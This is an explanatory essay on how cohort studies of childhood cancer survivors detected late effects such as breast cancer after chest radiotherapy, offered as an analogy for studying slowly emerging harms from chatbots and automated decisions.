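# What childhood cancer survivor studies can teach about detecting delayed harms from AI systems

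## How cohort studies find harms that appear years later

More than 80% of children with cancer who have access to current treatment can expect to survive into adulthood, according to the US National Cancer Institute's *Late Effects of Treatment for Childhood Cancer (PDQ®)*, a reference summary for doctors. The radiation and drugs that cure them can also cause late effects, which are health problems that appear months or years after treatment ends. Some late effects are subsequent neoplasms, meaning new tumours, benign or malignant, that are not a return of the first cancer. For example, a girl who receives radiotherapy to the chest may develop breast cancer decades later. Researchers found these harms by identifying large groups of survivors, recording each one's treatment, and following them for much of their lives.

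AI systems may pose a similar problem. Someone can talk to a chatbot every day for years before a change in their friendships becomes visible, and a family can live for years with the results of a decision that software made. Using the survivor studies as a model for finding such harms is an analogy, with no established research programme behind it. Whether the analogy holds depends on how cohort studies work and what they require.

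### Why a short test misses a late harm

An exposure is the thing whose effects researchers study, such as a radiation dose or the use of a chatbot. Latency is the time between an exposure and the appearance of the harm it causes. It can be as short as a few days. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Latent and Presumptive Periods*, a chapter on herbicides and cancer in Vietnam veterans, opens with the example of church picnic guests who fall ill within days of eating contaminated mayonnaise. Cancer takes much longer to appear. *Minimum Latency & Types or Categories of Cancer* (Howard, 2012) set minimum latencies for the US health programme that covers people exposed to the World Trade Center attacks: 0.4 years for leukaemias and lymphomas, four years for most solid tumours and 11 years for mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. Where estimates from statistical models differed, Howard's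 policy was to use the shortest, to give patients the benefit of the doubt. Typical latencies are much longer. The median was 32 years among 1,105 mesothelioma cases in a review that Howard used.

Drug trials are small and brief by comparison. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), an international guideline for drugs taken long-term for non-life-threatening conditions, calls for about 1,500 people in total, of whom 300 to 600 take the drug for six months and 100 take it for a year. The reasoning is that most side effects first occur within a few months. Regulators do not expect a programme of this size to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. Even if none of the 100 people treated for a year has a serious reaction, the true one-year risk could be as high as 3%, because a 3% risk would leave all 100 unharmed about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰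 ≈ 0.05).

Recruiting more people does not solve this. A trial of a million patients that ended after one year would miss a harm that takes ten years to appear. The guideline provides for larger and longer studies when animal experiments or related drugs give reason to fear late reactions, but someone has to suspect the harm first. In gene therapy, regulators suspected delayed harms from the start. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends long-term follow-up for delayed reactions, lasting 15 years for the highest-risk products, as RAPS's *Regulation of Regenerative Medicines* reports.

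Chatbot trials have been shorter than drug trials. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled studies of repeated chatbot use that lasted three to twelve weeks. Studies of this length can show that a chatbot changes how lonely people feel over a few weeks, but not what five years of use does.

### Following people instead of testing a product

A cohort study defines a group of people, records what they were exposed to, and follows them to see what happens. Unlike in a trial, the researchers do not decide who gets the exposure. Follow-up can start in the present or in the past, as IARC's *Cohort studies*, a textbook chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer agency, explains. In a prospective study, researchers record exposure now and wait. Richard Doll and Bradford Hill wrote to British doctors about their smoking in 1951, and researchers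 were still sending the doctors questionnaires four decades later. In a historical study, researchers use existing records to trace what has already happened. In the early 1950s, Case and co-workers listed men who had worked in the British chemical industry since 1920, searched for bladder cancers among them, and compared the count with the number expected from national rates. Because employers had kept records, they did not have to wait thirty years for an answer. But old records tend to be crude. They may give a job title rather than a dose, and they often omit smoking.

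People join and leave a cohort at different times, so researchers count person-years, the sum of the years each person was followed. One person's years can be split between exposure groups. IARC notes that in a ten-year study of nurses, a woman who took the contraceptive pill for seven of those years would add about 1.5 person-years to the non-users, 7 to the current users and 1.5 to the past users.

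The simplest comparison is the relative risk, which is the risk in the exposed group divided by the risk in the comparison group. When the comparison group is the general population, cancer researchers use the standardized incidence ratio (SIR), which is the number of cases observed in the cohort divided by the number expected at general-population rates. They calculate the expected number by multiplying the population's rate for each combination of age, sex and calendar year by the person-years the cohort spent in it, then adding up the results. A ratio measures the strength of an association but not its burden, because tripling a very small risk still leaves a small risk. To measure burden, researchers use the excess absolute risk, which is observed minus expected cases, divided by person-years. The National Cancer Institute's *Statistics in an MP-SIR Matrix* expresses it per 10,000 people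 per year.

An invented example shows how the measures work. Suppose that researchers follow 10,000 exposed people for 20 years and lose none of them, which makes 200,000 person-years, and that the disease occurs in the general population at a constant rate of 5 cases per 10,000 person-years. Real cancer rates rise with age, so the real calculation is done separately for each age group. The expected number in this example is 100 cases, and the researchers observe 300.

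| Period | Person-years | Expected cases | Observed cases | SIR | Excess per 10,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–10 | 100,000 | 50 | 55 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Years 11–20 | 100,000 | 50 | 245 | 4.9 | 19.5 |
| All 20 years | 200,000 | 100 | 300 | 3.0 | 10 |

Had the study stopped at ten years, it would have found almost nothing. When 50 cases are expected, chance alone produces 55 or more about one time in four, so reviewers would not have treated the result as a signal. A news report could fairly have said that ten years of research on 10,000 people had found no danger. The 20-year SIR of 3 is also misleading, because it averages a decade of near-normal risk with a decade of almost fivefold risk. A drug programme of 1,500 people would have been even less able to detect the harm than either the 10-year or the 20-year study. Even if everyone had stayed for a full year, the background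 rate would have produced less than one case.

The same numbers yield two more measures. One is cumulative incidence, the share of a cohort that has had the outcome by a given time. Here it is 0.55% at ten years, against an expected 0.5%, and 3% at 20 years, against an expected 1%, so the figure means little unless the time is given. The Childhood Cancer Survivor Study, a large North American cohort, provides a real example. The National Cancer Institute reports that 53.6% of its survivors had developed a severe, disabling, life-threatening or fatal condition by age 50, against 19.8% of a comparison group of siblings.

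The attributable fraction is the share of cases in a population that would not have occurred without the exposure, if the association is causal. In the invented cohort, it is 200 out of 300, or two-thirds. If those 10,000 people live in a town of 100,000 whose other residents are unexposed, the town has 1,200 cases and the fraction drops to one-sixth. Neither fraction shows which patients became ill because of the exposure.

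### How a comparison goes wrong

Every measure above compares an observed number with another number, and most mistakes come from the comparison number. Someone who drinks herbal tea for a cold feels better within a week, but if a neighbour who drank none recovers just as fast, the recovery is not evidence that the tea works. IARC describes the choice of the unexposed group as the most critical aspect of a cohort study's design. The general population is a convenient choice, but it has known faults. Among 6,678 male rubber workers in Ohio, researchers counted 489 deaths, compared with about 525 expected from national rates. The count was lower because people who hold jobs are healthier on average than a population that includes those too ill to work, and this difference can hide a real hazard. National rates are also a suitable comparison only when few people in the nation are exposed. If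 most of the country uses a product, the comparison will grossly understate any effect.

Confounding is a false or distorted association that arises because a third factor affects both exposure and outcome. For example, children with bigger feet read better because they are older and have had more schooling. A study of 4,320 uranium miners in Bohemia, which IARC uses as a teaching case, shows how researchers can assess confounding with incomplete data. The miners had 704 deaths from lung cancer against 138.6 expected, but nobody had recorded whether they smoked. A survey in other Czech mines found that 76% of the men smoked, compared with 66% of Czechoslovak men generally, a gap too small to account for a fivefold excess. The excess also grew with the dose of radon gas, from about three times the expected number of deaths in the least exposed miners to eight times in the most exposed. The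 miners also had 22 deaths from liver cancer against 13.2 expected, but that excess did not rise with radon, and the men were well paid and probably drank more than average. Radon is therefore a convincing cause of the lung cancers but an unlikely cause of the liver cancers, a distinction that would have been much harder to draw without dose records.

Selection into use is confounding that arises when people who already have a problem are more likely to use a product. For example, people who buy sleeping pills sleep worse than people who do not, and would have done so without the pills. Studies of companion chatbots, which are conversational AI systems used for company, emotional support or a simulated relationship, face the same problem because lonely people have more reason to want one. Statistical adjustment helps only if researchers measured loneliness accurately before people began using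 the chatbot. Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by using a natural experiment, which is an event outside their control, such as a ban or a model change, that alters exposure for some people and not others, regardless of their state of mind.

Another problem is loss to follow-up, which happens when participants leave a study before their outcome is known. Why they leave matters more than how many do. If a tenth of a cohort moves abroad for reasons unrelated to health, the study loses some precision, but if the same number stop answering because they have become ill, the study will miss the harm it set out to find.

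### Slow harms and harms noticed late

A delayed harm from an AI system could be a change in a user's health, skills or relationships, or a lasting consequence of an automated decision about someone who may never have used the system. Mitchell and colleagues sort the long-term effects of chatbots on users into socio-affective ones such as emotional dependence, cognitive ones such as lost skills, epistemic ones such as shifted beliefs, and clinical ones such as worsened mental illness. They also show why data from a single point in time can mislead. A user who mentions signs of depression ten times in one conversation may be exploring a topic, while ten mentions spread over ten weekly conversations may point to a person in trouble, even though the amount of text is similar.

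A harm discovered after ten years may have taken that long to develop, as when a professional who relies on a tool gradually loses the ability to work without it. Or it may have happened in the first month and gone unnoticed. If an agency's software wrongly stops a family's payments, the family is short of money at once, even if outsiders take years to see that thousands of others were in the same position. The National Academies similarly distinguish the time between exposure and the start of a disease from the time between its start and its detection. The second interval depends partly on biology and partly on access to care, the quality of screening and how much discomfort a patient will tolerate. Epidemiologists can rarely observe when a disease began, so they usually define latency as the entire time from first exposure to detection.

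The invented table has the same limitation, since its 245 late cases would look identical if half of them had been present but undiagnosed since the third year. Harms that are noticed late need a different remedy from harms that develop late. Better inspection finds a late-noticed harm sooner. Cohorts that examine survivors in a clinic find more late effects than cohorts that rely on questionnaires, because screening picks up conditions that the patients did not know they had. Inspection cannot find a harm that has not yet developed, so only time or a reliable early marker will help. One case can include both kinds of harm. A wrongful decision does damage immediately, and the resulting debt may break up a marriage years later.

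### What a cohort study needs

Only some exposures can be studied this way. The survivor and industrial cohorts shared five features, and researchers can check an AI system against each.

1. A list of the exposed. Researchers need to know who was exposed, from a source that someone drew up without regard to who later fell ill. Hospital files and payrolls have served well.
2. A record of dose. It should cover how much, when it started and when it stopped, with updates as habits change. Of the British doctors who answered both the first and last questionnaires, 62% smoked in 1951 and 18% in 1990–91. Errors in such a record, if they are unrelated to the outcome, tend to dilute a real effect.
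3. A comparison group. Its members should resemble the exposed people in everything that affects the outcome, apart from the exposure itself.
4. A definable outcome. Researchers must be able to identify it in the same way in both groups and across decades in which diagnostic habits change. A cancer registry makes this cheap. Where no registry exists, they have to build their own system of questionnaires or examinations.
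5. Long follow-up. It has to outlast the latency, with few people lost on the way. Nobody knows the latency of a new harm in advance, so a study that finds nothing has ruled out only the harms that would have appeared by then.

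## Breast cancer after chest radiotherapy for childhood Hodgkin lymphoma

Hodgkin lymphoma (Hodgkin's disease in older papers) is a cancer of the lymphatic system. For decades, doctors treated many young patients with radiation to the mantle field, which includes the lymph nodes of the neck, armpits and chest and exposes part of the breasts. Most of these patients survived. Women who had received the radiation as girls had a high risk of breast cancer, but until the early 1990s most studies that followed survivors found only a low risk.

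### Why the early studies found so little

Hancock, Tucker and Hoppe (1993), in *Breast Cancer After Treatment of Hodgkin's Disease*, noted that the reassuring results were odd, since much lower doses of radiation had caused breast cancer in other groups of women. They reviewed the records of 885 women treated at Stanford between 1961 and 1990. Follow-up averaged ten years. Twenty-five women had developed invasive breast cancer, which gave an SIR of 4.1 (they call it a relative risk).

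That average covers large differences by age at treatment. The SIR was 136 for girls treated before they were 15, 19 for those treated between 15 and 24, and 7 for those treated in their late twenties. For women over 30 it was 0.7, which means they had no excess risk.

A mixed group's SIR can hide a high risk among its youngest members. It is the average of the subgroups' SIRs, weighted by expected cases, and older women have nearly all of the expected cases. The whole cohort had 25 cases and an SIR of 4.1, so about six cases were expected at general-population rates. Only 76 of the patients were under 15 at diagnosis. Three of them developed breast cancer, which gave an SIR of 136, so the expected number was about 0.02. The girls had by far the highest relative risk, but their SIR got less than 1% of the weight in the average. A hospital with more middle-aged patients could easily have reported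 a ratio close to 1.

Short follow-up made the increased risk harder to detect. A girl who has radiotherapy at 13 is only 23 ten years later, and breast cancer is so rare at that age that even a hundredfold increase produces few cases. In the study by Hancock and colleagues, the SIR for the first 15 years after treatment was 2.0, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) was 1.0, which means no increase. From 15 years onwards, the SIR was 13.6.

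The figure of 136 rests on only three cases, and its confidence interval runs from 34 to 371. But even a 34-fold risk would call for a different kind of aftercare.

### A cohort made up of children

To measure the risk properly, researchers needed a cohort in which everyone had been young at treatment. The Late Effects Study Group, a collaboration of 15 hospitals in the United States, Canada and western Europe, had such a cohort. Each hospital listed all its childhood Hodgkin patients and copied their radiation doses, radiation fields and drugs from the clinical records. *Breast Cancer and Other Second Neoplasms After Childhood Hodgkin's Disease* (Bhatia, Robison and colleagues, 1996) covers 1,380 children who began treatment between 1955 and 1986. It extended the median follow-up to 11.4 years, from seven years in an earlier report on 979 children.

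The researchers counted 79 cancers in this cohort, excluding nine non-melanoma skin cancers. General-population rates predicted 4.4, giving a standardized incidence ratio (SIR) of 18.1. The roughly 480 girls had 17 breast cancers, compared with about a quarter of one case predicted by the same rates, for an SIR of 75.3.

Leukaemia, by contrast, appeared within a few years of treatment, and nobody in the cohort developed it more than 15 years after diagnosis. The incidence of solid tumours began to rise steeply at about 12 years and was still rising at the end of follow-up. A doctor who had followed these patients for a decade and seen leukaemia become rarer would have had good reason to think that the greatest danger had passed.

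The published median latency for breast cancer was 19.3 years, with a range of 2.4 to 28.5. *Breast Cancer Following Pediatric Hodgkin's Disease* (Robison, 2000), a final report on follow-up research for the US Army, lists the 17 cases individually, and the median of that list is 21.1 years. This difference matters less than a limitation of both figures, which is that researchers can calculate latency only from cancers that have already appeared, so the median tends to lengthen with follow-up. A larger North American cohort later had a median of 23 years and a range of 7 to 41.

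### How the 35% projection held up

Bhatia and colleagues also estimated that the cumulative incidence of breast cancer among the women would approach 35% by age 40, but few of them had reached that age. The typical patient was 11 at diagnosis and had 11 years of follow-up, so she was in her early twenties at last contact. Only seven of the 17 women in Robison's list were between 34 and 40 when they developed breast cancer, and the steepest part of the curve is based on those seven cases.

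Curves of this kind are unstable at the far end, where few women are still under observation. Each new case is counted as a share of the women who remain, so one case adds at most 0.4 percentage points to the estimate if 250 women remain at age 37, but up to four points if 25 remain. The confidence interval around the 35% estimate ran from 17.4% to 52.6%.

The estimate was probably too high as well as imprecise. The hospitals had documented contact with only 54% of the patients in the previous two years, and a hospital is more likely to hear about a woman with a new cancer than a healthy one. The calculation also treated patients who died as if they had left the study and might still develop breast cancer, which overstates the share of patients who develop it.

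Bhatia and colleagues (2003), in *High risk of subsequent neoplasms continues with extended follow-up*, reported on the same 1,380 patients after a median follow-up of 17 years. With the longer follow-up, the SIR for breast cancer fell to 56.7, and the cumulative incidence of solid cancers at 30 years fell from nearly 30% in the 1996 paper to 23.5%.

*Breast Cancer After Chest Radiation Therapy for Childhood Cancer* (Moskowitz, Chou and colleagues, 2014) provides the best check on the projection. It reports earlier estimates of breast cancer by age 40 of between 5% and 14%, less than half the 1996 figure. The figures are not fully comparable, because the range covers women who had chest radiotherapy for any childhood cancer, and Hodgkin survivors are at the higher end of the risk. But the study also included 678 Hodgkin survivors from the Childhood Cancer Survivor Study, who had 167 breast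 cancers, about ten times as many cases as in 1996. Cumulative incidence in that group reached 35% at age 50 (confidence interval 29% to 40%), so the early projection was roughly right about the scale of the problem but about ten years too early.

The SIR can fall even while survivors' excess risk is rising, because breast cancer becomes more common in all women as they age, which raises the expected number of cases. For Moskowitz's Hodgkin survivors the SIR was 23.1, less than a third of the 1996 figure. Their excess absolute risk works out at about 118 cases per 10,000 person-years, or more than one extra case a year for every 100 women. The 1996 data imply an excess of only about 30, assuming hospitals followed girls for as long as boys. Part of the gap arises because the later study began counting five years after diagnosis and so left out the years with the fewest cases, but most of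 the women's extra cancers still came later in life.

### Estimating the dose where the tumour grew

If radiation was the cause, women who received more of it should have had more breast cancer. The 1996 paper gave a first indication that they did. The relative risk was 5.9 for women who had received 20 to 40 grays (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation) to the mantle area and 23.7 for those who had received more than 40 Gy, compared with women who had received less than 20 Gy. With only 17 cases, the confidence interval for the highest group was wide, from 3.7 to 152.

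The dose prescribed to a treatment field is also a crude measure of the dose the breast received. Part of the breast may lie inside the field, part at its edge and part outside, so two patients with the same prescribed dose can receive very different doses at the site where a tumour later develops.

Peter Inskip of the US National Cancer Institute and colleagues dealt with this in 2009 by reconstructing the doses, as ecancer's *Breast cancer risk in survivors of childhood cancer quantified* reported. From a cohort of 6,647 women, again in the Childhood Cancer Survivor Study, they took 120 who had developed breast cancer and matched each with four who had not, by age at first cancer and time since then. Medical physicists used treatment records to estimate the radiation dose to the site of the tumour and to the ovaries. Because this was a case-control study inside a cohort, they needed detailed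 estimates for about 600 women instead of all 6,647.

The odds of breast cancer rose linearly with the radiation dose to the breast. At about 40 Gy, they were 11 times as high as in women with no radiation. A later analysis by Lene Veiga and colleagues followed the women through 2016 and included 271 cases. It found the same pattern, with an odds ratio of 3.9 per 10 Gy, according to Physician's Weekly.

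Inskip and colleagues also found that radiation to the ovaries protected women against the effects of radiation to the breast. Each gray to the breast added 0.36 to the odds ratio for breast cancer when the ovaries had received less than 5 Gy, but only 0.06 when they had received more. A woman who received 20 Gy to the breast would therefore have about eight times the normal odds with the lower ovarian dose and about twice the normal odds with the higher one. Inskip's explanation is that radiation damages breast cells, but hormones from the ovaries influence whether the damage turns into cancer. A dose high enough to stop the ovaries working removes that stimulus but also makes the woman infertile.

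Moskowitz and colleagues found the same protective effect. After they adjusted for chest dose, women whose ovaries lay in a radiation field had about 0.3 times the breast cancer rate of the other women. They had expected alkylating agents, a class of chemotherapy drugs, to lower the risk too, but found no such effect. The evidence for a hormonal effect is therefore strong for ovarian radiation and much weaker for chemotherapy.

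### The case for radiation as the cause

No single observation here would settle whether radiotherapy caused the breast cancers. For example, 16 of the 17 breast cancers in the 1996 cohort arose inside the radiation field or at its margin, as did 22 of 26 at Stanford. This counts against the idea that Hodgkin survivors are simply prone to cancer everywhere. But a mantle field covers or borders much of the breast, so a fair number of tumours would fall in or near it by chance.

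The link between reconstructed dose and breast cancer is harder to attribute to confounding. Doctors chose how much radiation to give according to the lymphoma, and sicker patients may have differed from others in ways that affect later health, but doctors did not choose the dose at one particular point in the breast. A confounding factor would have to vary closely with that dose and also have a much weaker effect in women whose ovaries had been irradiated.

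Breast cancer risk seems to depend on how much breast tissue is exposed as well as on the dose. Among women who had similar doses, those who had radiation only to the mediastinum, the central part of the chest, had about half the breast cancer rate of those who had it to the full mantle field. Moskowitz and colleagues also found a higher SIR after whole-lung radiotherapy at a median of 14 Gy than after mantle radiotherapy at a median of 40 Gy (43.6 against 24.2). Whole-lung treatment exposes much more breast tissue, which probably accounts for the high risk despite the lower dose. This second comparison is less certain because only 17 women in the whole-lung group developed breast cancer.

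Age gives good support, because the Stanford data show a steep fall in risk from childhood to age 30, which fits a cause that acts on developing breast tissue. Bhatia and colleagues suggested that puberty was the period of greatest risk, because 16 of their 17 patients had been between 10 and 16 at diagnosis. Inskip and colleagues, with far more cases and better dose estimates, found no significant difference by age at exposure. The contrast between girls and women over 30 is therefore secure, but the evidence for a special sensitivity at puberty is weaker.

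The timing of the cancers is further evidence of this, since the excess grew with the years after treatment. According to the US National Cancer Institute's account of *Breast Cancer Risk Among Young Women with Hodgkin Disease*, a 2003 study by Travis and colleagues, the risk did not diminish at the longest follow-up. Two of the cancers in the 1996 cohort do not fit this pattern. They appeared 2.4 and 4.3 years after the lymphoma, but Robison's summary of the evidence puts the latency of radiation-related breast cancer at ten years or more. Their cause remains unclear, because background risk does not explain them well either. General-population rates predicted less than a thousandth of a case in the first five years.

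Closer medical attention could also explain the excess of breast cancer, since doctors examine cancer survivors more often than other women and might find tumours that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Hancock and colleagues checked this by looking at deaths. The survivors were 5.1 times as likely to die of breast cancer as women in the general population, which closer examination alone could not have caused. Inherited risk was another possible explanation, though Bhatia and colleagues found no excess of cancer in the families of the 13 patients they could study.

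Finally, breast cancer had followed radiation in people who never had Hodgkin lymphoma, including atomic-bomb survivors, women who had repeated chest X-rays, and women who had radiotherapy for inflamed breasts after childbirth. A later review, *Breast cancer incidence and mortality in population studies of radiation exposure*, combined studies of such groups. Each gray of radiation added 1.55 times the normal risk in atomic-bomb survivors and 0.47 times in patients who had radiotherapy for conditions other than cancer. Radiation raised the risk across the groups, though the size of the increase varied a good deal.

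### Treatment and screening since then

Doctors now use less radiation than they did when these women were children. When the 2003 update appeared, David Walker of the United Kingdom Children's Cancer Study Group noted that all its breast cancer patients had received radiotherapy that was no longer routine (Cancer Research UK, *Survivors of childhood Hodgkin's disease have increased risk of cancer*, 2003). Waiting for late effects meant that by the time the evidence was firm, doctors had largely given up the treatments it described, and it was mainly useful to the women who had already had them.

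The National Cancer Institute reports that, across childhood cancers, survivors' risk of subsequent neoplasms fell significantly as doctors reduced the use and dose of radiation between 1970 and 1999. The overall health of Hodgkin lymphoma survivors has improved moderately. The NHS's *Impact of Risk-Adapted Therapy for Pediatric Hodgkin Lymphoma*, which summarizes a study of 2,996 survivors, reports that the risk of severe, life-threatening or fatal chronic conditions was 20% lower among survivors from the 1990s than among those from the 1970s. Smaller radiation fields do not remove the breast cancer risk. In Moskowitz's cohort, women who had only mediastinal radiotherapy still had 13 times the expected number of cases.

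These women therefore need to start breast screening long before most women do. In 2000 Robison's team proposed a first mammogram at 25, then one every three years until 40, and one a year after that. They also recommended monthly self-examination and a clinical examination every six months, starting at 15 or after treatment.

Moskowitz and colleagues describe a more intensive schedule that an international guideline group had recommended by 2014. Under it, women who had at least 20 Gy to the chest before age 30 have a mammogram and a breast MRI scan every year, starting at age 25 or eight years after radiotherapy, whichever comes later. Those starting points fit the data well, since the youngest woman to develop breast cancer in Moskowitz's cohort was 24 and the shortest interval after the first cancer was seven years.

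The 20 Gy threshold looks less justified now. Women who had received 10 to 19 Gy had about 30 times the expected number of breast cancers, and Moskowitz and colleagues argued that they would benefit from early screening too. Researchers have since tried to estimate each woman's risk instead of relying on a single cut-off. The ASCO Post's *Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Model for Childhood Cancer Survivors* describes a model developed with data from 1,120 survivors, with a median follow-up of 32 years, and tested on another 1,207. In 2025, Demoor-Goldschmidt, Lefresne and colleagues published another proposal for who should be screened, in *Long-term breast cancer risk post childhood cancer radiotherapy*.

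Early detection matters because many of these second cancers are fatal. Of the women in Moskowitz's cohort who developed breast cancer, 12% died of it within five years and 19% within ten. The researchers did not know how advanced the tumours were at diagnosis, so they could not tell how many of those deaths earlier screening might have prevented.

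## The Childhood Cancer Survivor Study and how it keeps track of people

Much of the later evidence on breast cancer came from the Childhood Cancer Survivor Study, which follows survivors of eight types of childhood cancer in the United States and Canada. It took a large organisation to find these people, work out what treatment they had received as children and stay in touch with them for decades. Earlier researchers had tried to do this within a single hospital.

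### One hospital and 634 patients

At the Gustave Roussy Institute, a cancer hospital in Villejuif, near Paris, one doctor, Schweisguth, treated all the children with cancer seen between 1942 and 1969 and actively followed them afterwards. *Long-term risk of second malignant neoplasm after a cancer in childhood* (de Vathaire, Schweisguth and colleagues, 1989) covers the 634 patients who were alive and free of disease five years after diagnosis. Thirty-two of them developed a second cancer, compared with 2.2 expected from general-population rates.

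| Years after first cancer | Person-years | Patients with a second cancer | Expected | Yearly rate | SIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 3,046 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.16% | 13.9 |
| 10–14 | 2,677 | 9 | 0.46 | 0.34% | 19.6 |
| 15–19 | 1,936 | 7 | 0.56 | 0.36% | 12.5 |
| 20–24 | 846 | 6 | 0.42 | 0.71% | 14.3 |
| 25 or more | 424 | 5 | 0.39 | 1.18% | 12.8 |

The yearly rate rose sevenfold while the SIR hardly changed, because the background rate of cancer also rose as the patients aged. The excess absolute risk in this cohort rose from about 15 per 10,000 person-years to 109. The rate after year 25 is based on only five cases, and the true yearly rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.8%. Even the low end of that range is as high as the highest plausible rate for the first period, so the rise is probably real.

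Larger studies have since shown that radiotherapy causes cancer, but this study had too few patients to rule that out or confirm it. The researchers found no effect of radiotherapy on the overall risk of a second cancer. The SIR was 15 in patients who had received it and 12 in those who had not. But only 106 of the 634 patients had gone without radiotherapy, and the confidence interval for their SIR ran from 3 to 32. The researchers also did not study dose.

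By January 1987 the hospital had lost touch with 41% of the patients. To see whether this distorted the results, de Vathaire and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the study had ended in January 1982, when the loss was 17%. The cumulative incidence at 25 years was almost the same (7.7% instead of 7.8%). France had no national cancer registry, so they used Danish rates for comparison. French women died of cancer at about two-thirds the Danish rate, so the expected number was probably too high and the true SIR somewhat above 15.

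### Finding people who left hospital as children

By the mid-1980s it was clear that studies of one or a few hospitals were too small and too short, and that their patients were often those easiest to reach, according to the European Genome-phenome Archive's *Childhood Cancer Survivor Study (CCSS)*, a description for scientists who want to use the data. Zuckerman and Srivastava (2010), in *Feasibility Study for Evaluation of the Childhood Cancer Survivor Study (CCSS)*, a review for the US National Cancer Institute, trace the CCSS to the late 1980s, when Leslie Robison and other researchers began planning a larger study. The researchers ran a pilot at four hospitals, and the institute has supported the full study since 1994.

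To be eligible, a person must have been diagnosed with one of the eight types of cancer before the age of 21, between 1970 and 1999, at one of 31 hospitals, and must have lived at least five years after diagnosis, whether or not the cancer had gone. The researchers first enrolled people diagnosed from 1970 to 1986 and later added those diagnosed from 1987 to 1999. *Health insurance among survivors of childhood cancer following Affordable Care Act implementation* explains that the second round included only some survivors of acute lymphoblastic leukaemia because the disease is so common among children. In all, 24,368 survivors completed the first questionnaire, along with 5,039 siblings of survivors, who serve as a comparison group.

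Each hospital could list its former patients, but many had last been there as children, and by the 1990s they had moved, married or changed their names. *Risk of Subsequent Neoplasms During the Fifth and Sixth Decades of Life* (Turcotte, 2015) reports that in the first round of recruitment, researchers could not locate 3,058 of the 20,690 eligible survivors. Another 3,203 declined, and 65 could not take part because of a language barrier. The remaining 14,364, or 69%, took part. In 2004 the study added a centre at the University of Southern California to trace people the first search had missed or the study had since lost touch with. Participants also receive a newsletter twice a year to tell them about the findings and keep them interested.

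*Early Symptom Warnings and Long-Term Health Conditions in Childhood Cancer Survivors* describes the design as a retrospective cohort with prospective follow-up. For example, a girl diagnosed with leukaemia in 1972 might have joined the study in 1995. Her follow-up starts in 1977, five years after her diagnosis. The retrospective data are her treatment records, which her hospital made long before anyone planned the research, and her answers to the first questionnaire, which asks what has happened since 1977. The prospective data are the health reports that researchers collect from 1995 onwards. The researchers therefore have 18 years of follow-up on the day she joins, instead of having to wait until 2013 for it.

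The cohort includes five-year survivors who died before recruitment began, and relatives answered for them. If the researchers had enrolled only people who were alive in the 1990s, they would have missed, for example, a man who survived leukaemia in 1975 and died of a brain tumour in 1985, and they would have concluded that survivors were healthier than they were.

### Working out what each child received

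Staff followed a standard procedure to copy participants' treatment from the medical records, including dates, operations, the doses of 22 chemotherapy drugs and the details of any radiotherapy. *Study design and cohort characteristics*, the paper that introduced the study, reports that they did this for 98% of participants. In Turcotte's analysis of survivors over 40, however, treatment was unknown for 9%.

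The radiotherapy records went to physicists at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. They scale a phantom, a computer model of the human body, to the child's age or size at treatment, then reconstruct the original radiation fields on it to estimate the dose to each organ, including organs outside the beam. Everyone has a dose estimate for each broad region of the body. For some studies, such as the work on breast cancer, the physicists calculate the dose at a more exact location.

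The M.D. Anderson group has used the same phantom for more than two decades and in over 120 studies, according to *Development of an age-scalable 3D computational phantom in DICOM standard*. The phantom gives an estimate for a typical child of a given size, but a real child's organs may have been a little closer to the beam or further from it. The software can also handle only beams in a single plane. That was standard when doctors planned radiotherapy in two dimensions, but newer treatments use beams from more angles, so later cohorts need a new model.

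### Finding out who became ill

Participants first filled in a 24-page questionnaire about their health, habits and family history, and the researchers have sent further surveys every two to three years. When someone reports a new tumour, the researchers look for the pathology report, which is the laboratory's description of the tissue, and a team at Nationwide Children's Hospital reviews it. If no report exists, they rely on other medical records or the death certificate. These checks remove errors, such as when a patient mistakes a return of the first cancer for a new one, but they cannot find tumours that nobody reported.

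Deaths are easier to find because the researchers can match names against the National Death Index, a US register of deaths. They do this for people who refused to take part as well as for participants, so their counts are more complete for deaths than for illnesses.

The comparison group depends on the outcome. For most cancers, US registries provide rates by age, sex and year, so researchers can calculate a standardized incidence ratio. The registries do not record non-melanoma skin cancers, which made up 1,574 of the 2,703 subsequent neoplasms in the study's 2010 analysis. Researchers include these tumours in the cumulative incidence but cannot calculate an expected number for them. No registry covers heart disease and other chronic conditions, so researchers compare survivors with a group of survivors' siblings, who grew up in the same families but did not have cancer.

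### Results at thirty years, and after ages 40 and 50

The 2010 analysis covered 14,359 survivors from the first round, on average 23 years after their diagnosis. Thirty years after diagnosis, 20.5% had developed a subsequent neoplasm, and 7.9% had developed a malignant tumour other than a non-melanoma skin cancer. The survivors had 802 of these malignant tumours against 135 expected, a standardized incidence ratio (SIR) of 6.0. The risk at 30 years varied with the first cancer, from 4.0% after a kidney tumour to 18.4% after Hodgkin lymphoma.

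More than half of that 7.9% arose in the third decade, since the figure at 20 years was 3.3%. A 2001 analysis had put the 20-year figure at 3.2%, so eight more years of follow-up barely changed it, unlike the early projection for breast cancer after Hodgkin lymphoma. This is probably because many participants had already passed the 20-year point by 2001.

Turcotte then looked at the 3,171 survivors who had answered a questionnaire after turning 40. Their SIR for new cancers from that age onwards was 2.2, well below the figure for the whole cohort, but 16.3% still developed a new cancer between 40 and 55. That estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 11.7% to 20.9%) because the researchers were still observing only 42 people at 55. British and Nordic cohorts lend some support to the SIR, with ratios of 2.5 and 2.3 for survivors in their forties and 1.7 in both cohorts for those in their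 fifties.

The first survivors to reach middle age are not representative of survivors as a whole. Hodgkin lymphoma usually develops in adolescence, so people who had it turn 40 sooner after treatment than people who had a kidney tumour as toddlers. Hodgkin survivors made up 30% of Turcotte's group but had 57% of its new cancers, mainly because of breast cancer. Julia Rowland, then head of the government's survivorship office, acknowledged this limitation in the National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Risk in Childhood Cancer Survivors Continues for Decades*.

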